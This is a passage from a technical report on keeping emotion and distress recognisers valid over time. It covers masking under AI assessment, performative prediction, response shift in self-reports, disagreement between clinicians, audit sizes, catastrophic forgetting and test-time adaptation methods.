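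Interviews can't measure how common masking is or how much it changes a recogniser's input. The best experiments on people's reactions to AI assessment come from hiring and college admissions. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants. In one, people rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 5.42 when nobody was assessing them, 5.60 when they expected a human assessor and 5.85 when they expected an AI. In another, people who expected an AI assessor also described themselves as less intuitive.

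People who expected an AI assessor presented themselves as more analytical than people who expected a human one, because they believed that AI values analytical people. The difference reversed when they first had to write down why an algorithm might also focus on emotions and intuition. So a news story about what an emotion recogniser measures could change how people behave towards it, even if the software and their feelings stayed the same. Telling participants that a human would make the final decision reduced the effect of AI assessment but did not remove it. Having a clinician review a recogniser's output may therefore not be enough to make patients behave naturally.

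These findings concern how applicants describe themselves when they want to be chosen. Employees who fear for their jobs probably have a similar reason to hide distress, but a patient who wants treatment may have a reason to exaggerate it. Goergen and colleagues also did not measure a recogniser's accuracy. These studies make it reasonable to infer that masking lowers a distress classifier's sensitivity, as in the example of the students, but they do not demonstrate it.

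### When a model changes the data it is judged on

When people react to a model's predictions, deploying the model changes the data that developers will later use to test and retrain it. Perdomo and colleagues (2020) named this problem and developed a mathematical theory of it in *Performative Prediction*. Let $\theta$ be the model's parameters and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ the distribution of the data that people produce while that model is in use. This distribution depends on $\theta$, unlike in ordinary machine learning.

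Suppose developers retrain on the newest data again and again. If $\ell(\theta,z)$ is the model's loss (its penalty for error) on an example $z$, each new model is

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(\theta,z)\big].$$

A model is *performatively stable* if it is already the best model for the data it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if

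$$\epsilon<\frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data to the model, so a change of one unit in $\theta$ moves the distribution by at most $\epsilon$. The loss's strong convexity $\gamma$ measures how sharply it curves around its minimum, and its smoothness $\beta$ limits how fast its slope can change as the data or the parameters change. If people do not react too strongly to a change in the model, each round of retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model to at most a fraction $\epsilon\beta/\gamma$ of what it was.

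For example, suppose an app predicts the mean distress score of a group of users and shows them the prediction. Users take some notice of it, so the mean they report becomes 10 plus half the last prediction:

$$m(\theta)=10+\tfrac12\theta.$$

With squared error as the loss, the best prediction is simply the mean that users reported last time. Starting from a prediction of 0, retraining gives

$$0,\;10,\;15,\;17.5,\;18.75,\;\ldots$$

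and the predictions approach 20, since $10+\tfrac12\times 20=20$. For squared error $\gamma/\beta=1$, and $\epsilon=\tfrac12$, so the condition holds and the distance to 20 halves each time.

The app's developers would see the error shrink from 10 points to 5, then 2.5, and might conclude that retraining was working. But the reported mean would have risen from 10 towards 20, so the model would end up accurately predicting distress it had helped to create. If the developers had stopped retraining when the model predicted 10, it would have stayed wrong because users would have kept reporting 15, but that is less distress than they would have reported with the accurate model.

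Minimising the prediction error directly would not help, because in this example the prediction with the smallest error, after accounting for users' reactions, is also 20. The objective rewards predictions that match what users report, whether the level of distress is high or low. A system rewarded for low distress would have an incentive to push that level down, which would create other problems.

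The same approach can model people who hide their feelings. Suppose actual distress stays at 10, but users report less distress when the app's prediction $\theta$ is higher, so the mean report is $10-\tfrac12\theta$. With repeated retraining, the predictions go 0, 10, 5, 7.5 and eventually settle at about 6.7. The model's prediction then matches the mean report but underestimates actual distress by a third.

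Stronger reactions can prevent retraining from settling. If users add the whole prediction to 10, rather than half the prediction, the predictions go 0, 10, 20, 30 and rise until they reach the top of the scale. Perdomo and colleagues also give an example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Something similar could happen if people avoided a phrase whenever a recogniser treated it as a sign of distress. Retraining would remove the link between the phrase and distress, people would start using the phrase again, and the next retraining would restore the link.

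The theorem is a poor guide to real recognisers for now. It assumes a strongly convex loss, which neural networks generally do not have, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that convergence is no longer guaranteed if any assumption fails. Retraining might still converge. Applying the theorem would also require measuring the sensitivity $\epsilon$, which describes how people react when one version of a model replaces another. Goergen and colleagues come closest to measuring it, but they compared AI assessment only with human assessment or no assessment.

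The theory also assumes that the data depend only on the model now in use. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the difference in loneliness persisted two weeks after people could use AI again, so some reactions may outlast their cause. Chatbots and writing assistants would also keep changing how people feel and write even if nobody retrained the recogniser. In the app example, the 10 would then drift, and retraining would have to account for both that drift and its own effects.

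Developers can use a comparison group to test whether a model has influenced the people it measures. The model's accuracy can't show this, because in the example it rises as the model's influence grows. If the developers withheld the predictions from a random half of similar groups, those groups would keep reporting about 10 while the others rose towards 20, and the developers would know that the app had caused the difference. They would still have to find out whether its users felt worse or had only begun to answer the questionnaire differently.

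## Whether people's own reports keep their meaning

A recogniser needs new labels to relearn, and developers usually get them by asking people how they feel or by having trained judges decide. If the meaning of those labels changes, a recogniser that relearns from them changes too. Health researchers call a change in how a person understands or uses a self-report scale *response shift*.

*Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "response shift" to a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues, who evaluated a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although interviews suggested that the programme had helped. Howard attributed this to a change in their idea of what counts as dogmatic, which led them to grade themselves more strictly.

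### Three ways to get from 6 to 7

Suppose a woman with a chronic illness rates her energy at 4 out of 10 and her friendships at 8. She gives the two equal weight, so she rates her wellbeing at 6. A year later nothing in her life has changed, but she answers 7. Any of three changes could explain it:

| | Energy | Friendships | Sense of purpose | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 4 | 8 | not considered | 6 |
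| Changed internal scale (*recalibration*) | 6 | 8 | not considered | 7 |
| Changed priorities (*reprioritisation*) | 4 | 8, counted three times | not considered | 7 |
| Changed idea of wellbeing (*reconceptualisation*) | 4 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

In the first case, she has met people who are far more exhausted than she is, and now calls the same energy level a 6. *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of interview studies, found that patients recalibrate by comparing themselves with people in poorer health. In the second, her friendships have come to matter more to her than her energy. In the third, she has started to count purpose as part of wellbeing, though she would have rated it 9 a year earlier too.

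Her voice and sleep haven't changed, so a recogniser retrained on her new answer will give the same signals a higher score. More data won't fix this if many people change in the same direction, because response shift is a systematic error rather than a random one.

### A score that stays at 7

The opposite can also happen, with a score that stands still while life improves. Prati and Senik (2026), in *Is It Possible to Raise National Happiness?*, describe it with a simple formula. Let $h_t$ be a person's satisfaction at time $t$, measured in the units of their original scale. The score they report is

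$$R_t=\frac{h_t-k_t}{d_t},$$

where $k_t$ is how far the bottom of their scale has moved and $d_t$ is how much the scale has stretched. At the start, $k=0$ and $d=1$.

Suppose a man rates his life satisfaction at 7 in 2020. By 2025 it has risen to 8 in the old units, but the best and worst lives he can imagine have both risen by one point, so he reports $8-1=7$ again. If the 2025 survey also asks how satisfied he was in 2020, he applies his new scale and answers $7-1=6$.

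Suppose a man reported a satisfaction of 7 in 2020, reports 7 again now, and now rates his 2020 satisfaction as 6. A researcher can use these three answers to estimate the man's current satisfaction on his 2020 scale. He thinks he has gained one point since 2020, so if his whole scale shifted equally, his satisfaction is now 8 on the old scale. If only the top of his scale moved, it is $7\times 7/6\approx 8.2$.

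Another possible explanation for his answers is that he has got used to his better life and feels exactly as he did in 2020. Economists call this adaptation the *hedonic treadmill*. In that case his second 7 is correct, and he says 6 for the past because he remembers his old circumstances rather than his old feelings and judges them by what he expects today. Prati and Senik write that both explanations fit the same observations and that no study has definitively separated them.

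Suppose a fixed recogniser, trained in 2020, gives him an 8 in 2025, but he reports a 7. Its developers conclude that it has drifted and retrain it until it outputs 7. This corrects an error if he got used to his new life, but introduces one if he changed how he uses the scale. The developers can't tell from his current answers which of these happened.

### Whether life-satisfaction scales drift

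Prati and Senik applied their method to American surveys from 1959 to 2008, in which people placed their lives on a ladder from 0 (the worst possible) to 10 (the best possible). Income per person almost tripled over the period, while reported satisfaction showed no clear trend within any of the three survey series. Yet in every survey people placed themselves higher than they said they had been five years earlier, by 0.74 points on average. If they had gained that much every five years, the scores should have climbed steadily.

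If a shifting scale explains all of this, American satisfaction roughly doubled by 2008. If the scale stretched instead, satisfaction rose to about 17 on the 1959 ladder, which had only ten steps. Prati and Senik consider these figures implausibly extreme because they are based on the assumption that nobody gets used to anything. They also find a flat trend implausible and expect the true trend to lie in between.

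Correcting for changes in how people use the scale can also reveal a fall in satisfaction. Ukrainians reported the same average satisfaction in 2023, during the Russian invasion, as in 2018. But in 2023 they remembered 2018 as much better than they had rated it at the time, which implies a drop of about two points on the scale as they used it in 2018.

The reliability of these corrections depends on how well people remember their past feelings. When Americans recalled how they had rated their lives two weeks earlier, their answers were too low by 0.12 points on average. Prati and Senik allow for an error of that size and assume it is no larger after five years. They support this assumption by showing that British participants recalled their income bracket with about the same average error after two years as after one. But people can look up their past income, which they can't do with a past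 feeling.

*Feeling Good or Feeling Better?*, an earlier paper by the same two economists, treated such gaps as faulty memory. It found that people overstate how much their lives have improved, and that unhappy people exaggerate how much theirs have worsened. Some of the Ukrainian drop could therefore be exaggeration. The corrected scores do fit people's own sense of change better. Among 990 British participants, changes in corrected scores correlated at 0.53 to 0.60 with whether people said they were more satisfied than a year before, compared with 0.34 for changes in reported scores. However, the correction and the comparison both depend on what people remembered on the same day, so a shared memory error would also produce this result.

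Asking people directly gives simpler evidence. Of 1,627 Americans, 42% said their idea of the best possible life had risen over five years, 20% said it had fallen and 38% saw no change. A contributor to *Shifts in subjective well being scales*, an online discussion, cites contrary evidence from Germans who picked one of nine drawings to show how their satisfaction had changed over the years. Their choices matched their recorded scores well, which would be surprising if their scales had moved a lot. Some drift seems likely, but nobody has a reliable estimate of its size.

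### How researchers test for a changed scale

*Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 150 studies of patients' self-reports. Of these, 130 found some response shift, but it appeared in only 793 of the 4,868 effects tested (16.3%). The typical recalibration was 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, and changes in priorities or concepts were usually smaller. These sizes are probably too high, because they come from a subset of results in which response shift was far more common than overall. Still, a recalibration half the typical size would be at least as large as the drop in self-rated loneliness caused by giving up AI assistants, which was 0.10 standard deviations.

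Researchers use three main tests, and each depends on an assumption that often fails.

**Re-rating the past.** In the *then-test*, people rate their earlier state again at the end of a study, using their current standards. *Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of Bill, a patient who rated his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. Looking back, he thinks the 8 should have been a 6. By his current standard, his pain fell by one point rather than three.

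The test assumes that Bill remembers his earlier pain and that he reasons the same way when answering both later questions. In *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases*, researchers asked patients to explain their answers, and neither assumption held. Patients often described a different starting point from the one they had described at the time. Their reasoning also differed more between the two questions asked together than between the start and end of the study. A 2026 study of knee surgery, *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, notes that there is still no valid way to separate recalibration from poor recall.

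An *anchoring vignette* is a short description of an invented person, whom participants rate on the scale they use for themselves. If they rate the same description higher a year later, their standard has presumably changed. This inference holds only if they judge the invented person as they judge themselves and understand the description the same way each time.

In *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes*, Topp, Heesen and colleagues (2020) asked 100 patients with psoriasis or multiple sclerosis to rate 16 vignettes, and 93 of them did so again three to six months later. Agreement between a patient's first and second ratings ranged from 0.11 to 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. Most of the average ratings hardly changed, but individual ratings fluctuated, mainly at random, so they couldn't serve as a fixed reference for other measurements.

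**Checking whether the questions still fit together.** The third test is statistical. A questionnaire such as the PHQ-9 has several items, and a common model of the answer to item $j$ is

$$x_j=\tau_j+\lambda_j\eta+\varepsilon_j.$$

Here $\eta$ is the underlying state, such as depression, and $\varepsilon_j$ is random error. The intercept $\tau_j$ is the average answer when $\eta$ is zero, and the loading $\lambda_j$ is how strongly the answer depends on the state. The questionnaire has *measurement invariance* over time if the intercepts and loadings stay the same. A changed intercept suggests recalibration, and a changed loading suggests new priorities. If an item has no loading at one time and a clear one at another, people may have changed their idea of what they are rating.

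The test compares items with one another, so it cannot detect a change that shifts them all in proportion to their loadings. If every intercept rises by $\lambda_j c$, the answers look exactly as they would if $\eta$ had risen by $c$. The test also cannot be applied to a single question about life satisfaction, because there are no other items to compare it with.

Within those limits, some questionnaires keep their meaning over time. *The Eight-Item Center for Epidemiological Studies Depression Scale* (Schlechter, Ford and Neufeld, 2022) found that the scale stayed invariant over nine waves of a survey of people over 50 in England, which began with 11,391 participants. In a German sample, a version of the questionnaire that supplied Kintsugi's labels was invariant from the second month to the twelfth, but not when researchers included the first assessment (*Longitudinal measurement invariance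 of the patient health questionnaire in a German sample*). *Concordance between self- and clinician ratings of depression during inpatient treatment* found that, for adolescents in hospital for depression, neither their own ratings nor their clinicians' were invariant.

In the German and adolescent samples, the meaning of people's answers changed early, when they were new to the questionnaire or to treatment. A recogniser trained on people's first answers and retrained on their later ones could pick up this change. Therapy may add to the change. *Depression Reappraisal and Treatment Effect* describes a trial with 155 patients in which recalibration hid part of their improvement, and more so after psychotherapy than after medication. A chatbot that helps people talk through their feelings might plausibly have a similar effect. Researchers often don't test whether answers have kept their meaning.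 *Time and gender measurement invariance in the modified Calderon depression scale* reports that only 2 of 17 studies in a meta-analysis of changes in depression over time had tested for invariance.

### Error, change of mind or new categories

If a changed standard is a measurement error, developers should remove it before the model relearns. The man who reports 7 twice would then get a label of 8 the second time. To collect the data for this correction, Prati and Senik recommend asking people about their current satisfaction first, then about their satisfaction a year ago, and at least once about their satisfaction two weeks ago to estimate the memory error. The correction keeps old and new outputs on one scale, but only if people's standards really changed.

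Others see a changed standard as a legitimate change of mind. Topp and colleagues note that response shift is contestable as a bias, since it may be a desirable adaptation to illness. If the woman in the first example now cares more about friends than energy, her 7 is correct by her present values, and correcting it back to 6 would overrule her. Developers who accept this would retrain their models on her current answer, but would have to stop treating the rise from 6 to 7 as evidence that her life had improved.

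After the birth of a child, it can be hard to tell whether people's satisfaction scale has stretched or their idea of the best life has changed. In German data from the 1980s, people reported slightly lower satisfaction after the birth, but Prati and Senik's correction for a stretched scale turned this into a gain. They add that a child may change what people think the best life consists of, rather than how much they expect from it. If so, the scores before and after the birth measure somewhat different things, and no correction makes them fully comparable.

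Accepting every change of mind can also lead to errors, because people can unconsciously lower their hopes to fit the options they have, which philosophers call *adaptive preferences*. Someone who has lost most of their friends may come to rate a lonely week as a good one. A recogniser retrained on such answers would label loneliness as contentment, and one retrained on Ukrainians' reports from 2023 might indicate that the war had left their wellbeing unchanged.

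Correcting people's reports is easiest to justify for recalibration, where the person gives the same amount of pain or tiredness a new number. It is hardest to justify when their priorities have changed, since there is no obvious reason to prefer their old values to their new ones. An overall score doesn't show which of these has happened.

Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the review that questioned how reliably faces reveal emotion, argues for a constructionist theory, in which the brain constructs emotions by interpreting bodily sensations with concepts learned from a culture. A racing heart before a speech may become fear in one person and excitement in another. If Barrett is right, emotional categories and the experiences people have through them can both change over time, which is a deeper difficulty than people changing how they label a fixed state called "fear".

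Relearning would then have to revise the list of emotions as well as the scores. A recogniser built to choose among 27 emotions can't detect a 28th, however many new labelled examples it is trained on, so developers would have to ask people to describe their feelings in their own words. They also couldn't assume that "anger" means the same thing in old and new outputs. Barrett's theory is disputed, and even if it is right, broader dimensions such as pleasantness may remain comparable for longer than named emotions.

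### How far trained judges agree

Developers could avoid some of these problems by asking clinicians to supply the labels, but clinicians often disagree about how distressed someone is. In *CBT-Audio* (2026), five experts rated patients' distress on a five-level scale in 194 speech clips from therapy sessions. On average, pairs of experts chose the same level only 50.4% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.44, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

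Most studies of chatbot conversations ask clinicians to grade the chatbot's reply rather than the user's state. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes a review of more than 1,800 replies to users in serious situations, including psychosis, suicidal thoughts and emotional reliance on the chatbot. Clinicians agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable.

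Some of that agreement is due to chance. Two clinicians who each randomly called half the replies undesirable would agree 50% of the time. If each randomly called one in five undesirable, they would agree 68% of the time.

The figures also limit how well any recogniser can score. Suppose each reply has a right grade, and each clinician independently finds it with probability $a$. Two clinicians then agree with probability

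$$A=a^2+(1-a)^2.$$

For $A$ between 0.71 and 0.77, $a$ is between about 0.82 and 0.87. A recogniser that was always right would therefore match a single clinician only 82% to 87% of the time, and one that matched 95% of the time would have learned that clinician's mistakes. Under the same assumptions, a majority vote of three clinicians would be right 92% to 95% of the time.

Taking a vote among clinicians helps much less if they disagree on principle. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), Jafari, Rust and colleagues had three psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot replies on eight qualities, after a 90-minute session to align their standards. Only about 27% of the variation in ratings reflected differences between the replies. The psychiatrists disagreed more about replies on suicide and self-harm than about replies on ADHD.

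The three psychiatrists disagreed most about whether a reply was clear about the AI's limits. Of the 170 replies that one psychiatrist rated 4 out of 5, another rated 163 a 2. The stricter one wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not a professional. The other was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't pose as therapy. Averaging their ratings gives a 3, which reflects neither psychiatrist's judgment. Three psychiatrists are too few to show how common such disagreements are, but their ratings suggest that collecting more may not reveal a shared standard.

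More detailed instructions can help raters agree. The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) reports that clinicians gave matching ratings only 36% to 48% of the time for an early version of a test of how chatbots handle suicide risk. In a later validation study, *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations and reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The conversations and measures differed, so the two results are not directly comparable. A rubric can also produce agreement by settling a dispute in advance, for example by requiring the explicit reminder, but that agreement doesn't show that users are better off.

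The choice of clinician can still change the results. In *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026), two clinicians on the research team labelled 94 conversations. Replacing one clinician's labels with the other's changed the measured results by up to 9.8 percentage points but reversed no conclusions. If a relearned recogniser improves by less than that, the improvement may depend on whose labels are used.

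Judges find it easier to agree on behaviour they can see. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 114 conversations donated by users of Character.AI and Replika. Five researchers, none employed as clinicians for the task, looked for 14 behaviours related to emotional overreliance, such as letting the AI decide whether one's feelings are justified. Median agreement was 0.73, but agreement on compulsively returning to the chatbot was only 0.53. At least one of the behaviours appeared in 63.2% of conversations, but the researchers found signs of harm in only 10.5%. A recogniser trained on these labels could detect the behaviours accurately without reliably identifying who is being harmed.

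Judges' standards can also change over time, sometimes deliberately. OpenAI warns that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones because it keeps revising its definitions and tools. But conversations, unlike feelings, can be saved, so clinicians could regrade a fixed set of old ones after each revision. Developers could then measure how much the standard had changed before retraining their models on the new grades.

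## Methods for updating a recogniser during use

A developer can update an outdated recogniser while people continue to use it. This *relearning* is usually a cycle in which the developer detects a change, obtains labels, updates the model, tests it on old and new cases, and then releases the new version or returns to the old one. Labels are the expensive part, so many methods try to do without them. In experiments, these methods have helped with unfamiliar faces and sometimes with unfamiliar recordings, but they can't detect that people have begun to hide what they feel.

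### One update cycle

Take again the university whose classifier flags distress in students' messages. At release, its sensitivity was 0.8 and its specificity 0.9.

Since monitoring the messages can miss hidden distress, the university also needs regular audits, in which someone interviews a sample of students and compares the results with the flags. Accuracy will vary by chance from one audit to the next, so Iovine and colleagues add up the deviations over time. If $A_0$ is the accuracy at release and $A_h$ the accuracy at audit $h$, the running total is

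$$S_h=\max\big(0,\;S_{h-1}+|A_h-A_0|-\epsilon\big),\qquad S_0=0,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tolerance for chance variation. The model counts as having drifted once the total passes a chosen limit.

For example, suppose the tolerance is 2 percentage points and the limit is 10. If accuracy starts at 88% and the next four audits give 86%, 84%, 82% and 80%, the total goes 0, 2, 6, 12, and the university acts after the fourth audit. A single audit at 80% followed by a return to 88% would bring the total to 6 and then 4, so the university wouldn't act. Iovine and colleagues compute the total after the fact, but a developer could update it after every audit.

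They also measure a model's *stability horizon*, the time for which it keeps at least a chosen fraction of the accuracy of a model trained on current data. With the fraction set at 60%, models that sorted satellite photographs by land use lasted about five years on average. That setting would be much too low for a distress classifier. If a newly trained one has a balanced accuracy of 85%, 60% of that is 51%, barely better than guessing.

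Once an audit shows a decline, the university needs labelled messages for retraining as well as for measurement. It can retrain on the messages that would improve the classifier most, such as those that are hardest to classify. It still needs a random sample to measure performance, because a classifier does much worse on hard messages than on ordinary ones.

How much of the model to change depends on what went wrong. If distress has only become more or less common, developers can adjust the model's output probabilities without changing its parameters. If students express distress differently, developers have to retrain at least the final layers on new labels. Retraining the whole network can fix more mistakes but can also introduce more new ones.

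The developers then test the new version on recent cases that they kept out of training, and on older cases to check that it still handles them. A recogniser that has learned to treat the skull emoji as laughter should do worse on messages from 2012, so a lower score on those messages is not a fault. But if some people still use the emoji in the old sense, the lower score suggests that the recogniser now misreads them. Someone therefore has to review the old test cases and decide which labels still hold.

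Before the switch, the university could run both versions on the same messages for a few weeks. Otherwise a jump in the flag rate on the day of release might look like a change in the students. The university should also decide in advance which results would make it go back to the old version. Going back undoes a bad update, but it doesn't make the old version valid if the students have changed. In that case, it may be better to stop using the scores until new labels arrive. A run of successful updates doesn't prove validity, since repeated retraining can settle on a model that is accurate partly because people adjust to its predictions.

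Updates to emotion recognisers will be subject to legal conditions in the European Union. The AI Act classes emotion recognition from faces, voices and other biometric data as high-risk, which means that systems need a conformity assessment. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced by myctrl.tools, requires a new assessment after a substantial modification. Changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128* adds that the first assessment must have covered them. A provider could probably declare in advance that it will adjust a threshold within stated limits, but an unforeseen update might need a new assessment. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the high-risk requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of uses that includes emotion recognition, and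 from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The Act will apply to systems already on the market by then only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

### How many interviews an audit takes

Only distressed people help to estimate a classifier's sensitivity. To estimate a sensitivity $s$ to within a margin $d$, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

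$$n=\frac{1.96^2\,s(1-s)}{d^2}$$

distressed people. For a sensitivity near 0.8 and a margin of 5 percentage points, that is $3.84\times 0.16/0.0025\approx 246$. If 10% of students are distressed, the auditor has to interview about 2,460 students at random to find that many. At fifteen minutes each, the interviews would take 615 hours. The same interviews would also give the specificity to within little more than one point, since most of the students are not distressed.

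With 1,000 students, the university can't reach this precision alone. Even if it interviewed everyone, it would find only 100 distressed students, so it could estimate how well the classifier will do on similar students in future with a margin of about 8 points. It would have to pool its results with those of other universities or over several years.

Using the classifier's flags to decide whom to interview saves very little time, because the auditor has to find the cases the classifier missed, and only about 2.4% of unflagged students are distressed. Even the best division of interviews between flagged and unflagged students requires about 2,170 interviews, about 1,860 of them with unflagged students.

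A large fall in sensitivity takes far fewer interviews to detect than a small one. If sensitivity has fallen from 0.8 to 0.5 because students are hiding their distress, a sample with 30 distressed students will usually reveal the fall, which means about 300 interviews at 10% prevalence. A university could therefore run a small audit every term and a large one only when the small one finds a problem.

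All these figures depend on the interviewer being able to tell who is distressed. Suppose the classifier misses 20 of 100 distressed students, and 10 of those 20 also hide their distress from the interviewer. The audit then counts 90 distressed students, 80 of whom the classifier flagged, so the measured sensitivity is 0.89 instead of 0.8. A larger sample doesn't remove this overestimate, which is largest when all the students the classifier misses also hide their distress from the interviewer.

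### Forgetting and replay

Retraining a neural network only on new examples can ruin its performance on old ones. The same parameters serve many different inputs, so an adjustment that improves the answer for one face can spoil the answer for another. Researchers call a severe loss of this kind *catastrophic forgetting*. Geoffroy, Maumy and Prevost (2025), in *Feature Aggregation for Efficient Continual Learning of Complex Facial Expressions*, use a standard measure of it. Let $a_{i,j}$ be a model's accuracy on task $j$ after it has trained on task $i$. After $k$ tasks, the average forgetting is

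$$F_k=\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k-1}\Big(\max_{i<k}a_{i,j}-a_{k,j}\Big),$$

which is how far accuracy on each earlier task has fallen from its best level. If a recogniser's best accuracy was 90% on one group of people and 80% on another, and an update for a third group leaves it with 84% and 78%, it has forgotten 4 points on average.

The usual remedy is *replay*, in which developers keep some old examples and mix them with the new ones so that the model learns new answers without losing the old ones. This takes storage and means keeping people's faces, voices or messages for as long as the model is in use. People who agreed to a single screening for depression may not want a company to keep the recording for years. In *generative replay*, a second network produces artificial examples that resemble the old data, so the developers can delete the originals. But that network needs a lot of computing,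 and it can also forget if developers keep training it.

Replay also preserves outdated links between expressions and feelings. If the stored messages include the skull emoji with its old label, every update will retrain the recogniser on the old meaning. Developers therefore have to check the replay examples as well as the old test cases. Generated examples are harder to check because they don't come from a person whose feelings could be compared with the label.

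Geoffroy and colleagues avoid replay by giving each expression its own statistical model. They used 5,060 laboratory photographs of 230 people making 22 expressions. The system first learned seven basic expressions, such as joy and anger, and then five groups of more complex ones, such as "happily surprised" and "sadly fearful". The parts that extract features from a face stayed fixed, so learning a new expression did not change the models of the old ones.

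Accuracy on the old expressions still fell. By the end, average accuracy across the groups was 57.5%. A comparison model that learned all the expressions together was hardly more accurate, so the fall came from adding new expressions that looked like the old ones, not from learning them in sequence. The same could happen whenever developers add an emotion to a recogniser's list. If they added "wistful", some cases previously labelled "sad" would be labelled "wistful" instead, and comparing how many people were sad before and after the update would be misleading even if the recogniser had forgotten nothing.

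### What each source of labels can correct

Developers can update a recogniser without labels, or with pseudo-labels from a model, labels from annotators, or people's own reports. The methods that take more effort can correct kinds of error that the easier ones can't.

| Source | Main cost | What it can correct | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | Computing time | A change in how common each state or each kind of input is, if developers know which of the two changed | Any change in what an expression means |
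| Pseudo-labels | Computing time | Unfamiliar faces, voices or microphones, if most of the recogniser's answers are still right | Mistakes that the recogniser makes consistently and confidently |
| Annotators | Several people's time for each example | New slang and other changes that observers notice | Feelings that people don't show |
| The person's own report | The person's time and patience | A changed link between expression and feeling, including masking that the person admits | Changes in how people use the scale, and feelings they won't report |

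Annotators can label a stored recording years later, but people can report a feeling reliably only around the time they have it, so developers can't go back for self-reports they didn't collect. But extra annotators don't help if people's feelings don't show, as with the speech model that matched listeners' ratings but not the speakers' own. A sensible compromise is to train mostly on annotators' labels and save self-reports for the audit, to check whether those labels were good enough.

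An experiment on pain gives an idea of how much true labels add. In *Progressive Multi-Source Domain Adaptation for Personalized Facial Expression Recognition*, Zeeshan, Pedersoli and colleagues (2025) adapted a recogniser to one new person at a time, using videos of patients with shoulder pain. They used labelled images of 20 other patients. The system started with the patients whose images most resembled the new person's and added the rest one by one, while a replay memory kept up to 2,000 images from earlier patients. It also gave the new person's images pseudo-labels by classifying each image and its mirror image, averaging the two sets of probabilities, and accepting the result only if its confidence passed a threshold that began at 0.91.

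Across five new people, the recogniser averaged 78% accuracy without adaptation, 88% with pseudo-labels and 96% with true labels. The 96% is a best case, because that version trained on labels for every image of the person. Pseudo-labels closed more than half of the gap without anyone having to label images. They helped least for the person on whom the recogniser was initially worst, raising accuracy from 68% to only 74%, compared with 94% for true labels. Five people are too few to establish a pattern, but one would expect this result if good pseudo-labels depend on a good starting model.

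Errors in pseudo-labels can also accumulate, especially in video, where one wrong label can be repeated across many nearly identical frames. *Test-Time Adaptation via Cache Personalization for Facial Expression Recognition in Videos* (Sharafi, Zeeshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores examples of a new person's face with the labels it predicted, and consults them when it classifies later frames. To limit errors, it stores a frame as a reliable example only if the label matches the majority over the last three frames, the model is confident, and the label agrees with a fixed set of labelled examples from the three training subjects whose data are most similar to the new person's.

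They tested it on ten people from a video collection in which researchers had applied either painful heat or no heat, so the labels did not depend on anyone's reading of a face. Accuracy was 69.7% without adaptation, 78.7% with adaptation but without the three checks, and 81.0% with the full system. The full system's average improvement was 11 points, but the benefit varied a lot from person to person. The F1 score was 100% for two people but 33.3% for another, which is what a recogniser would score by giving the same answer for every video when half of them show pain.

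The most useful check was the comparison with fixed examples. It protects the system from its own mistakes by tying new labels to old ones, so it would also reject correct evidence that an expression's meaning has changed. A looser check would accept that evidence, but also more errors, and the system cannot distinguish them without outside labels.

### Eleven methods for adapting without labels

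*Test-time adaptation* means updating a model on the unlabelled inputs it receives during use. *Test Time Adaptation for Speech Emotion Recognition* (Dong, Jia and Dang, 2026) compared 11 such methods, most designed for classifying images or transcribing speech. The comparison used two collections of recordings, IEMOCAP and RAVDESS. In IEMOCAP, ten speakers hold scripted and improvised conversations. In RAVDESS, 24 professional actors speak the same two sentences with different emotions.

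The researchers tested adaptation in three kinds of task. In the first, a model had to adapt to new speakers from its training collection. In the second, a model trained on IEMOCAP's scripted speech had to adapt to its improvised speech, which Dong and colleagues treat as natural. In the third, a model trained on one collection had to adapt to the other, using the four emotion categories they share. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

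| Task | No adaptation | Best of 11 methods | Worst of 11 methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| New speakers, IEMOCAP | 67.1 | 67.6 | 66.6 |
| New speakers, RAVDESS | 72.5 | 73.8 | 69.6 |
| Acted to natural speech | 51.3 | 51.5 | 46.1 |
| IEMOCAP to RAVDESS | 37.8 | 43.8 | 28.7 |
| RAVDESS to IEMOCAP | 50.0 | 50.2 | 48.9 |

Only the fourth task shows a sizeable gain. T3A, the best method on that task, averages the features of the clips that the model most confidently classifies as, say, angry, and uses the average as its new standard for anger. Uncertain clips have no influence, which probably helps when a model is wrong about most of them. But in the opposite direction, from RAVDESS to IEMOCAP, T3A raised accuracy by only 0.2 points.

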